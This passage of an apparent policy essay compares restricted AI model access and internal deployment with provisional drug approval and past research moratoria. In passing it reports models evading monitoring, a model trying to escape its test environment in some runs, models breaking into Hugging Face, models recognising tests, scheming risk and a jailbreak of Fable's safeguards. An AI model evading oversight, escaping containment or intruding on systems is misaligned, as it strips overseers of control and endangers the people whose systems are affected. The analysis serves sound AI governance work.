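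Larger commercial losses did not consistently lead to shorter halts. The grounding of the MAX, the most expensive halt, ended only when the regulator was satisfied. The NRC's halt cost little, but the agency still worked to a deadline. Pressure did end the halt in England, where ministers had to answer to voters for high gas prices and could lift the moratorium themselves. Whether the people who bear the cost can also decide when to resume seems to matter more than who they are.

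### The halts that people forget

All five cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often halts succeed. A halt that collapses after a few weeks produces no conference, court ruling or official history, and a call for a halt that everyone ignores leaves even fewer records.

When Berg gave up his tumour-virus experiment, he stopped only himself, and within two years other scientists were planning similar work. Historians remember his decision because a successful halt followed it. If the 1974 letter had failed, the decision would probably be little known. England's halt of 2011–12 is much less well known than the one that followed, although it shows more clearly how a safeguard can satisfy a government and still fail.

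Historians' accounts will overstate how often moratoria succeed if they cover successes more often than failures. Suppose 20 groups each declare a moratorium, and half of the moratoria collapse. If historians write about nine of the successes but only two of the failures, a reader will find 11 cases and calculate a success rate of 82%, when the true rate is 50%.

Some successes are missing too, because a moratorium that lasts long enough may become a law, and people then call it a ban and leave it off lists of moratoria. Correcting for these gaps would mean tracing what followed every public call for a halt in a field, including the calls nobody heeded. The five cases cannot show how often halts work. They are better evidence of what happens once a halt has held for several months. By then its organisers have already got everyone to stop, which is probably where most attempts fail.

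## Restricting access to selected users

The biologists at Asilomar chose to continue most of their experiments inside laboratories built to contain the risk. An AI developer that lacks a convincing safety argument can do something similar by releasing its model only to people it has reason to trust.

The developer picks organisations, checks who they are and what they want the model for, and sets terms of use. With a few hundred customers instead of millions, it can keep records of what they do and investigate unusual activity. It can also offer the public a general version and give vetted users one that will help them look for security flaws. As the evidence improves, it admits more users or unlocks more functions.

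Having fewer users lowers the risk even before any vetting. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A hundred million users would include about 1,000 such people. A group of 10,000 employees at selected companies would have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI published the model's weights, it could not withdraw any version after release. The restricted models of 2026 run on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can cut off a user at any time.

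### Which risks restriction removes

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of general release carries a 1.0% chance of a catastrophe through misuse, 0.3% through the model's own misaligned behaviour and 0.2% through theft of the model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1.5%, the sum of the three, because two are very unlikely to happen in the same year.

| Who can use the model | Misuse | Misaligned behaviour | Theft | Total |
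|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Vetted users | Close to 0 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The developer's staff | Close to 0 | 0.3% or more | 0.2% | 0.5% or more |

Vetting removes two-thirds of the risk. If the risk threshold were 1%, the developer could release the model to vetted users but not to the public. If the threshold were 0.1%, it could not release the model to either group.

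The benefit depends on misuse being the largest risk. If misaligned behaviour accounted for the 1.0% and misuse for the 0.3%, the total would still be 1.5%, but vetting would only reduce it to 1.2%. Restricting access is therefore a much better response to misuse than to scheming.

A scheming model will scheme no matter who uses it. A small group of expert users might notice sooner, which could reduce the 0.3% a little, but the users whom developers trust most also tend to run the most important systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on the code of most of its selected partners could affect more than 100 million people. A misaligned model that planted a flaw in that code would do far more damage than a misaligned model helping a student with an essay. Close monitoring should help, but Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports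 that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at evading monitoring.

Restricting access does little to prevent theft of a model's weights, because they are stored in the same data centres however many people use the model. A model that is not for sale may even be more tempting to steal. An attacker could also steal a vetted user's login, which would give access to the model but not its weights.

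### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and promised a public report within 90 days.

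Anthropic (2026) reported the first results after 45 days, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing*. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had itself used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 so far.

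These results are evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but they do not show that the public could use it safely. Anthropic said that general release would require "far stronger safeguards" and that no company had yet developed them.

Anthropic then widened access quickly, admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

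On the same day, Anthropic repeated that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Fable passes some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The two announcements are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, and it gave up some precision with Fable. Its head of research products, Dianne Penn, told Axios that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work.

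But the safeguards may not have been strong enough either. Within days, Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's cyber abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The government's export controls led Anthropic to take both offline. By the end of June, Mythos was back for a limited group.

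In August Anthropic extended the benefits of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to more people without giving them direct access to the model. Customers of a security product can have Mythos scan their code, and they receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes. They cannot type instructions to the model, and a person must approve each fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access poses the greatest risk because an attacker can then try to steer the model.

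Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to applicants on any paid plan. By late November, vetted security teams and life scientists could use the newest version, Mythos 5.2, and the public could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards added. In less than eight months, Anthropic had gone from restricting a whole model to restricting only some of its capabilities.

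By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an exception for some vetted security customers, who can for now keep their existing agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data. Anthropic is developing a way to run its checks on data stored by the customer. Until that is ready, Anthropic will find it harder to investigate those customers' past use.

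### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to selected testers from the start, with plans to admit more. It had already been giving vetted security researchers a version of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, with fewer guardrails.

The release rested mainly on OpenAI's own judgment of its safeguards. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might wrongly flag ordinary customers' legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In late November, Anthropic was still comparing Mythos with a separate model called GPT-6 Cyber, which suggests that OpenAI had not added the advanced functions to its general product.

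Google's restriction was much shorter. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and first gave it to governments and trusted partners through the Fairwind Program. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, only approved teams may use the model, and they may not share or resell their access. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google planned to admit other users once it was convinced that the model was sufficiently robust.

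On 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that when Google used the model internally, its engineers submitted over 35% more AI-written code and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Those figures show that Argon is useful but have little to do with whether it resists misuse. Google may well have had better safety evidence from before the launch. If so, the restricted phase was closer to a staggered product launch than to a test that Argon could have failed.

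### Keeping a model inside the company

Internal deployment is the most restrictive form of access, since only the developer's own staff can use the model. In August Anthropic had a model, "Model 2", that was apparently more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would like their companies to treat all future frontier models this way.

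The argument for keeping a model inside the company is that the company knows every user, can record everything they do and can switch the model off without cutting off customers. Criminals cannot sign up for it. Outsiders could still benefit from the model's work through products for science, mathematics or business, much as Anthropic's security customers benefit from Mythos without using it directly.

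In November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models. In the worked example, limiting access to staff instead of vetted users removes no further risk, because vetting had already dealt with misuse. The risk from misaligned behaviour could rise, since staff often give a model more freedom inside the company's systems than a customer would. Mills points out that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

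The worked example leaves out the most serious problem because it concerns the next model. A developer's staff use their best model for AI research. If it doubles their speed, a successor that would have taken a year takes six months, and the company has half as long to prepare a safety argument for it. Keeping the current model from the public does not prevent this, and may make it worse if researchers get the computing power that customers would have used.

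Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group Fast.ai, proposed almost the reverse of internal deployment. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else would have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but a company in second place could use the top model to build a better one. General access would also bring back the risk of misuse. Still, Howard was right that a developer's private use of its best model can accelerate AI as much as a release can.

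Companies' safety rules have mostly concerned release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes further and applies its safeguards for Critical models even to those OpenAI never plans to release.

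### Power over who gets access

Restricted access lets a few companies decide who may use the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Several of the first partners were already among the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A bank left out could not easily tell whether it was excluded because its security was too weak or because its rivals had asked first.

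The conflict of interest is sharper when a developer restricts people who might compete with it. When outside researchers used Fable 5 to build frontier AI, Anthropic at first switched them to a weaker model without telling them. After protests, it made the switch visible but kept it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes a social media user who observed that a company sincerely worried about safety would often act just like one trying to entrench its own power, so outsiders can't settle the question by guessing at Anthropic's motives.

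Restricting access could raise fewer concerns if someone other than the developer chose the users. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Short of that, a developer could publish its selection criteria, name the organisations it admits where security allows, and give reasons when it refuses an applicant. Opening applications to anyone with a paid account, as Anthropic did in October, is an improvement on choosing partners privately.

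These reforms would make access to a restricted model fairer, but they would not reduce the developer's advantage. A company that keeps its best model for itself needs no criteria for choosing users. Concentration of power is therefore a stronger objection to internal deployment than to a programme that keeps admitting more vetted users.

### Outside scrutiny

Researchers without access to a model cannot test it. When Anthropic reported its early Glasswing results, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company was withholding details and in effect asking people to trust it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* also disputes the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. VulnCheck, a security company, describes findings that included three false alarms, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability. The results from Anthropic's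 much larger sample were far better, but Anthropic chose what to publish about it.

Developers can restrict access to a model and still let independent testers examine it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. But Anthropic declined to let the institute test a later version, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers can buy access to a public model after release, but they can test a restricted one only if the developer lets them. A restricted programme should therefore guarantee places for independent testers and let them publish what they find.

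### Defenders without the tools

A hospital outside the programme has to defend itself without the best model, while attackers may be using one nearly as good. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos, Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. According to a joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

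This objection is weaker because, by May, Mythos was finding flaws faster than people could fix them. Some maintainers of open-source software had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Giving the model to ten times as many organisations would have added to the backlog of volunteer-run projects, but it would have helped companies that can repair their own code. Tools that scan code and suggest repairs are a sensible way to reach those companies. Vetting also favours organisations with good security, which probably need the help least.

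### Restrictions that last too long or end too soon

A restriction can become permanent because nobody has to justify keeping it. The developer still earns money from its vetted customers, and a wide release would expose it to blame if something went wrong. This has not happened with Mythos, whose group of users has kept growing. It might happen with Model 2, because Anthropic has not announced any way for the public to get access.

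The opposite danger is that a developer drops its restriction when a rival releases a similar model. As Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios, "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI declared Astra a Critical cyber model only three months later, though it did add safeguards.

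Gleave's remark applies well to misuse, because criminals can choose whichever model is easiest to abuse. But a restriction that lasts only a few months can still help if defenders use the time to fix flaws, because the fixes remain whatever rivals release. By late May, defenders had fixed at least 75 serious open-source flaws that an attacker with a similar model might otherwise have exploited, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

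Sceptics suspect that some restrictions are partly marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with that view, noting that Anthropic sold the public a version of Mythos with added safeguards two months after calling the original too dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic had never formally planned to make the preview version generally available, so withholding it may not have been much of a sacrifice. But Anthropic had said it would add those safeguards before a public release, and the jailbreak that alarmed the government suggests the danger was real.

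### Conditions for widening and withdrawing access

Restricting access is an intermediate step only if the developer has said what would end the restriction. Anthropic's "far stronger safeguards" and Google's "sufficiently robust" are reasonable aims, but an outsider could not tell when either had been met. A written condition could require that independent attackers fail to get past the safeguards within a fixed number of hours, and that reports of the model overstepping its instructions stay below a stated rate. It should also set a date by which the developer must publish the results, so that the restriction cannot continue merely because nobody has reviewed it.

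A clean record among vetted users is limited evidence that wider access would be safe. Suppose 200 organisations use a model for six months without misusing it, which makes 1,200 organisation-months. By a standard rule of thumb, when something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.25% per organisation per month. If the developer then admitted 100,000 organisations, it could not rule out 250 cases of misuse a month. The real figure could be higher, because the first 200 were chosen for being trustworthy.

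The same record is more informative about misaligned behaviour, since a model may deceive a trusted user as readily as anyone else. Restricted use therefore provides its best evidence about misalignment, which is also the risk that restriction reduces least. To learn about misuse, a developer has to hire people to attack its safeguards and then widen access gradually, checking for misuse at each step.

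The conditions for withdrawing access matter just as much, and the suspension of Fable and Mythos in June shows why. Gleave called the government's approach "very ad hoc". Ninety minutes' notice may be right in an emergency, but a water company that relies on a model to monitor its network needs to know beforehand what could cut off its access and what it can use instead. The developer could list the triggers, such as a confirmed jailbreak, a stolen login or a vetted user caught misusing the model. It should also name who decides, and keep a weaker model ready to take over the way Opus 4.8 does when Fable refuses a request.

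OpenAI already has part of such a rule. When it accepts a model's risks under its governance framework, it records why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. If OpenAI published those conditions for each restricted model and committed to suspending access when one of them occurred, customers would know in advance what would cause them to lose access.

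## Provisional approval in medicine and other regulated fields

OpenAI decides for itself whether its reasons for accepting a model's risks still hold, whereas an outside regulator makes that judgment when a drug or pesticide has provisional approval.

A complete provisional approval scheme has a defined, lower standard of evidence, a reason for urgency, a duty to supply the missing evidence, a date for expiry or review, and a power to withdraw approval. Few real schemes have all five working in practice.

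### Accelerated approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug after trials show that patients who take it feel better, function better or live longer. Such trials can take years, and in the early 1990s people with AIDS were dying while they waited for new drugs. In 1992 the FDA opened a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases.

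A company on this route can rely on a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain that a surrogate has to predict how patients' health changes when a drug changes the measurement, not merely correlate with their health. LDL cholesterol has been validated this way for heart disease, but accelerated approval also allows unvalidated surrogates.

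Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug while it runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If the trial fails, or the company never finishes it, the FDA can withdraw the drug. An accelerated approval has no expiry date, so a drug with an unfinished trial stays on sale until the FDA or the company withdraws it.

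### Conditional authorisation in the European Union

The EU's version does have an expiry date. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets four requirements. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks on the existing data, it must be likely that the company can supply full data, and the drug must meet an unmet medical need. The benefit of having the drug now must also outweigh the risk from the missing data.

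Each authorisation lasts one year. The company applies for renewal at least six months before the end and reports on the studies it owes. The European Medicines Agency publishes these obligations and their deadlines. The expiry date guarantees a review but seldom ends an authorisation. If the company applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, and the Commission can renew it year after year.

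### Emergency use and hydroxychloroquine

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product that it reasonably believes "may be effective". The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The authorisation lasts as long as the emergency declaration unless the FDA revokes it earlier. The FDA may require the maker to collect data, but the scheme does not routinely require a confirmatory trial.

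On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a trial. The evidence was mainly laboratory results and small, weak studies. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, citing new trial results and reports of serious heart problems.

The most important results came from RECOVERY, a British trial that had begun that March. In the final figures, 27% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not. Researchers could answer the question within weeks because the trial enrolled thousands of patients and about a quarter of them died. The American authorisation did not require such a trial, and American doctors learned from the British one that the drug did not work.

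### Conditional registration of pesticides

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can register a pesticide with a new active ingredient before the company has finished the required studies, if it has not had reasonable time to do them. The EPA must judge that using the pesticide in the meantime is in the public interest and will not cause unreasonable harm. The company must then submit the missing studies by a deadline.

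The EPA registered Bayer's insecticide flubendiamide in this way in 2008. Bayer agreed in advance to give up the registration if the EPA found that the chemical did unreasonable harm. In January 2016 the EPA found that it did, because of the danger to small freshwater animals, but Bayer refused to give up the registration. The EPA cancelled it that July after a formal hearing, but farmers could still use up the flubendiamide they had bought.

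The EPA knew what Bayer had to provide, but in 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies with conditional registrations had submitted their studies on time.

| Scheme | Evidence needed at the start | Reason for urgency | Duty to complete the evidence | End of the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
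| US accelerated approval | Effect on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit | Serious disease | Confirmatory trial | When the FDA withdraws it |
| EU conditional authorisation | Positive balance of benefit and risk on incomplete data | Unmet medical need | Studies with published deadlines | After a year, unless renewed |
| US emergency use | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective | Declared emergency | Only what the FDA adds as a condition | With the declaration, or on revocation |
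| US conditional pesticide registration | No unreasonable harm expected in the meantime | Public interest | Missing studies by a deadline | On cancellation, or at a date the EPA sets |

### How often the missing evidence arrived

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024. Trials had confirmed a benefit for 189 of them, 45 had left the market, and 110 were unresolved. The group, which favours the scheme, points out that 87 of the unresolved ones were less than about five years old.

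*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a newer count by the consultancy Precision AQ, runs to December 2025 but leaves out vaccines and gene therapies. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) followed only American cancer drug approvals in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. For Europe, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) traced 26 cancer medicines up to March 2025 in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*.

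| Count | Approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research, US, to 2024 | 344 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Precision AQ, US, to 2025 | 291 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Tibau and colleagues, US cancer drugs | 167 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues, EU cancer drugs | 26 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

Of the 234 American approvals in the first row that reached an outcome, 81% were confirmed. The final rate will probably be lower, because the unresolved approvals are likely to include a higher proportion of failures. Tibau and colleagues found a median of 3.1 years from approval to confirmation and 3.8 years from approval to withdrawal.

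A drug can also win full approval without helping patients live longer or better. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that the FDA provisionally approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. Of those that later won full approval, a third had improved neither survival nor quality of life.

In Europe, the median time to a final outcome was about four and a half years, so a typical one-year authorisation needed at least four renewals. In the United States, Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the average time to full approval for cancer uses fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. Some of that fall may not be real, because the average leaves out the slowest recent cases, which have not finished.

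Defenders have a strong reply to these figures, which is that waiting also leads to deaths. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022.

### Makena and late studies

Makena was a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 after a trial of about 460 women, in which it cut births before 37 weeks from 55% to about 37%. Researchers struggled to recruit Americans for the confirmatory trial, since they could get the drug from a doctor without risking a placebo, and most participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

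The trial's results came out in 2019. Among about 1,700 women, roughly 11% gave birth before 35 weeks whether they had taken the drug or not. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the drug's approval ended in April 2023. Doctors could therefore keep prescribing Makena for four years after the trial found no benefit.

Manufacturers have contested only three proposed withdrawals, but late studies are common. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials were past their original deadline. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 18 overdue among 67 unconfirmed American cancer approvals. A company earns money from the drug while the trial runs, so it has little reason to hurry a result that might end its sales.

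### Aducanumab and misleading surrogates

Biogen's aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Two large trials had already tested whether it slowed patients' decline, and their results conflicted. The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid, and three advisers resigned.

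A surrogate is most useful when the outcome it predicts is still years away. For aducanumab, the FDA already had direct evidence about the outcome, and its advisers had found that evidence inadequate. People whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed called this use of the scheme a "salvage option" and a bad sign for a drug's prospects. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, required more clinical data before it would pay for this type of drug without restrictions. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling aducanumab and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

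Amyloid may still be a useful surrogate, since lecanemab, another drug that clears it, modestly slowed patients' decline in a later trial. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, even though its effect fell far short of what FDA staff thought necessary. They thought it would need to raise levels of a missing protein to at least 10% of normal, and it raised them to less than 1%. Its confirmatory trial missed its deadline, and the company was still selling the drug a decade after approval.

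Direct evidence can mislead too when a trial is small. The EU authorised Lartruvo, a sarcoma drug, in 2016 after an early trial in which patients given the drug lived longer. According to Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, the company had to report on a larger trial by January 2020, shared preliminary results a year early, and lost the authorisation because the drug did not work. A good scheme should withdraw drugs that turn out not to work, but Lartruvo was the only one of the 71 conditional authorisations in their study that ended for lack of efficacy.

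### Why regulators hesitate to withdraw a product

When a regulator withdraws a product, the people who lose access are easy to identify, and some of them believe the product helps them. The gene therapy Elevidys treats the same muscle disease as Exondys 51. After several patients died of acute liver failure in 2025, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping it, without following the usual withdrawal procedure. Parents campaigned for its return, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could still walk.

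Regulators also know that delaying a decision leaves people exposed to harm. Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed to show a benefit in its confirmatory trial, and some patients suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval in 2024 but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, then asked the company to withdraw it in 2025.

### What Congress changed in December 2022

After the aducanumab dispute, Congress gave the FDA new powers over confirmatory trials. The agency may now require a trial to be under way before it approves the drug. By the date of approval, it must set the trial's conditions, which can include recruitment targets and a completion date. Companies report on progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

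The new procedure made withdrawal faster, but the company still gets notice, an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA used it to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so, compared with 30 months for Makena.

FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) counts a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date credible, and its first participants. There is some evidence that starting trials early speeds up full approval. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA figures showing that cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the trial was already running and 4.9 years if it started later.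 Companies that start early may be better organised or more confident in their drugs, so the rule might not produce the whole difference.

The rule also has exceptions for cases where evidence is hardest to get. In September 2025 the FDA approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, which has fewer than 150 living American patients, although the company was not due to start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial until early 2026. The company had planned to fund the trial by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval.

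### Arguments over approval for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, under which a developer would need official permission. It acknowledges the challenges an agency would face and lists several steps that governments should seriously pursue before applying such a regime to frontier models. It also cites a more doubtful 2024 paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, which argues that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because regulators would struggle to define the product, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties develop and deploy a system.

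Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, was more concerned about timing in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He points out that a drug trial measures effects that researchers name beforehand, and that a nuclear risk assessment covers a limited set of accidents. AI could cause many kinds of harm, and he thinks good evidence about some of them may be impossible to get until the dangerous systems exist. Mature risk management could take decades to develop.

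He therefore recommends releasing the risk management practices themselves early and correcting them later. A company would publish a rough set of safety commitments, try them and revise them as problems appear, as software companies do with the first version of a product. Critics could then focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it settles the questions it has left open.

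Karnofsky defends publishing imperfect safety policies early, which doesn't imply that companies should release dangerous models early. In practice the two are hard to separate, because companies release models under whatever policy they have, and a mistake in the policy may become apparent only when a model does harm. OpenAI's monitoring improved after its models broke into Hugging Face, which supports Karnofsky's view that companies learn by trying. But revising a policy does not always strengthen it. In its 2026 revisions, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop when safeguards fell short. Karnofsky's approach was easier to accept in 2024, when developers could still argue that their models were incapable of serious harm.

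### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Accelerated approval mainly postpones proof that a drug works. Drug schemes are not designed to postpone proof of safety, which an AI developer lacks when it has no convincing safety argument. According to FDA guidance, although accelerated approvals may rest on smaller and shorter trials, those trials may reveal less about rare or delayed side effects.

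Rare catastrophes make this much worse. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A year without one is 99% likely for that model and certain for a perfectly safe model, so it favours safety by only about 1.01 to 1. The developer would need nearly 250 such years to reach the 12 to 1 ratio that Greenblatt's scheming calculation requires. A trial of 1,700 women was enough to test Makena because about one in nine gave birth early.

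A regulator could use the rate of milder, more frequent events as a surrogate for the risk of catastrophe. For example, if a model tries to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did in one experiment, 200 runs give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. But doctors could validate cholesterol as a surrogate by following patients until some had heart attacks, whereas nobody can validate an AI surrogate against a record of catastrophes. Unlike tumours, some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

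Models are also replaced quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, whereas Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take four months and confirming the benefit of a provisionally approved drug takes about three years. A study of one model still gives some evidence about the next if the two share training methods and safeguards, but that evidence weakens with each change.

Withdrawal is the one area where AI can be easier than medicine, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on computers it controls, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, much as the EPA could not easily recall the flubendiamide on farms. Withdrawing a model also cannot undo the research it has done, so a stronger successor that a company spent six months building with it would still exist.

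Patients also agree to take a provisionally approved drug, and most of the risk falls on them. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could harm people who never used it, so users' consent does much less to justify a provisional release.

### What an AI version would need

Provisional approval for AI would need an authority that can refuse permission. How the authority relaxes its evidence requirements should depend on which safety argument is incomplete. A developer with a finished control argument could run a model on its own computers for vetted users while outsiders finished checking its alignment evidence. A developer without any convincing argument would get no permission, because a deadline for the missing work is useful only if someone knows how to do it.

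European drug law distinguishes between missing data that a company can supply later and data that nobody can collect. A conditional authorisation requires the company to be likely to supply the missing data. When the full data cannot be collected, for instance because the disease is too rare, the EU can authorise the drug under "exceptional circumstances", and it does not expect that authorisation to become an ordinary one. An AI developer that needs an undiscovered method for ruling out scheming has more in common with the makers of these drugs, but its product could affect far more people than a treatment for a rare disease.

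An applicant should tie the reason for urgency to a particular use. Finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do is a good reason to give security teams a model early, but it does not justify releasing the model to everyone. A regulator should also reject applications that use provisional approval as a fallback after a full safety case has failed. Aducanumab received provisional approval as a fallback of this kind.

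Outside testers would have to start before the permission took effect and finish within weeks, while the model is still in use. It would also help to study what carries over from one model to the next, such as the monitoring system, the containment and the training method, because each new model would then need a shorter check of what had changed.

The permission should lapse unless the regulator renews it. When a renewal decision is late, the EU keeps the drug available to protect patients who depend on it, but many users of an AI model could switch to an older one for a few weeks. If one of the agreed triggers for withdrawal occurs before the permission expires, the regulator should be able to withdraw it without the developer's cooperation, unlike the EPA, which needed a hearing when Bayer refused to cooperate.

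Finally, the terms would have to cover actions that withdrawing approval cannot reverse. The developer could not publish the weights during the provisional period and would need separate permission to use the model to build a more capable one. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before such use is a small step in this direction. A regulator could easily see whether a company had published the weights, but would need access to its internal records to know how its researchers were using the model.

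## Lowering the standard of proof

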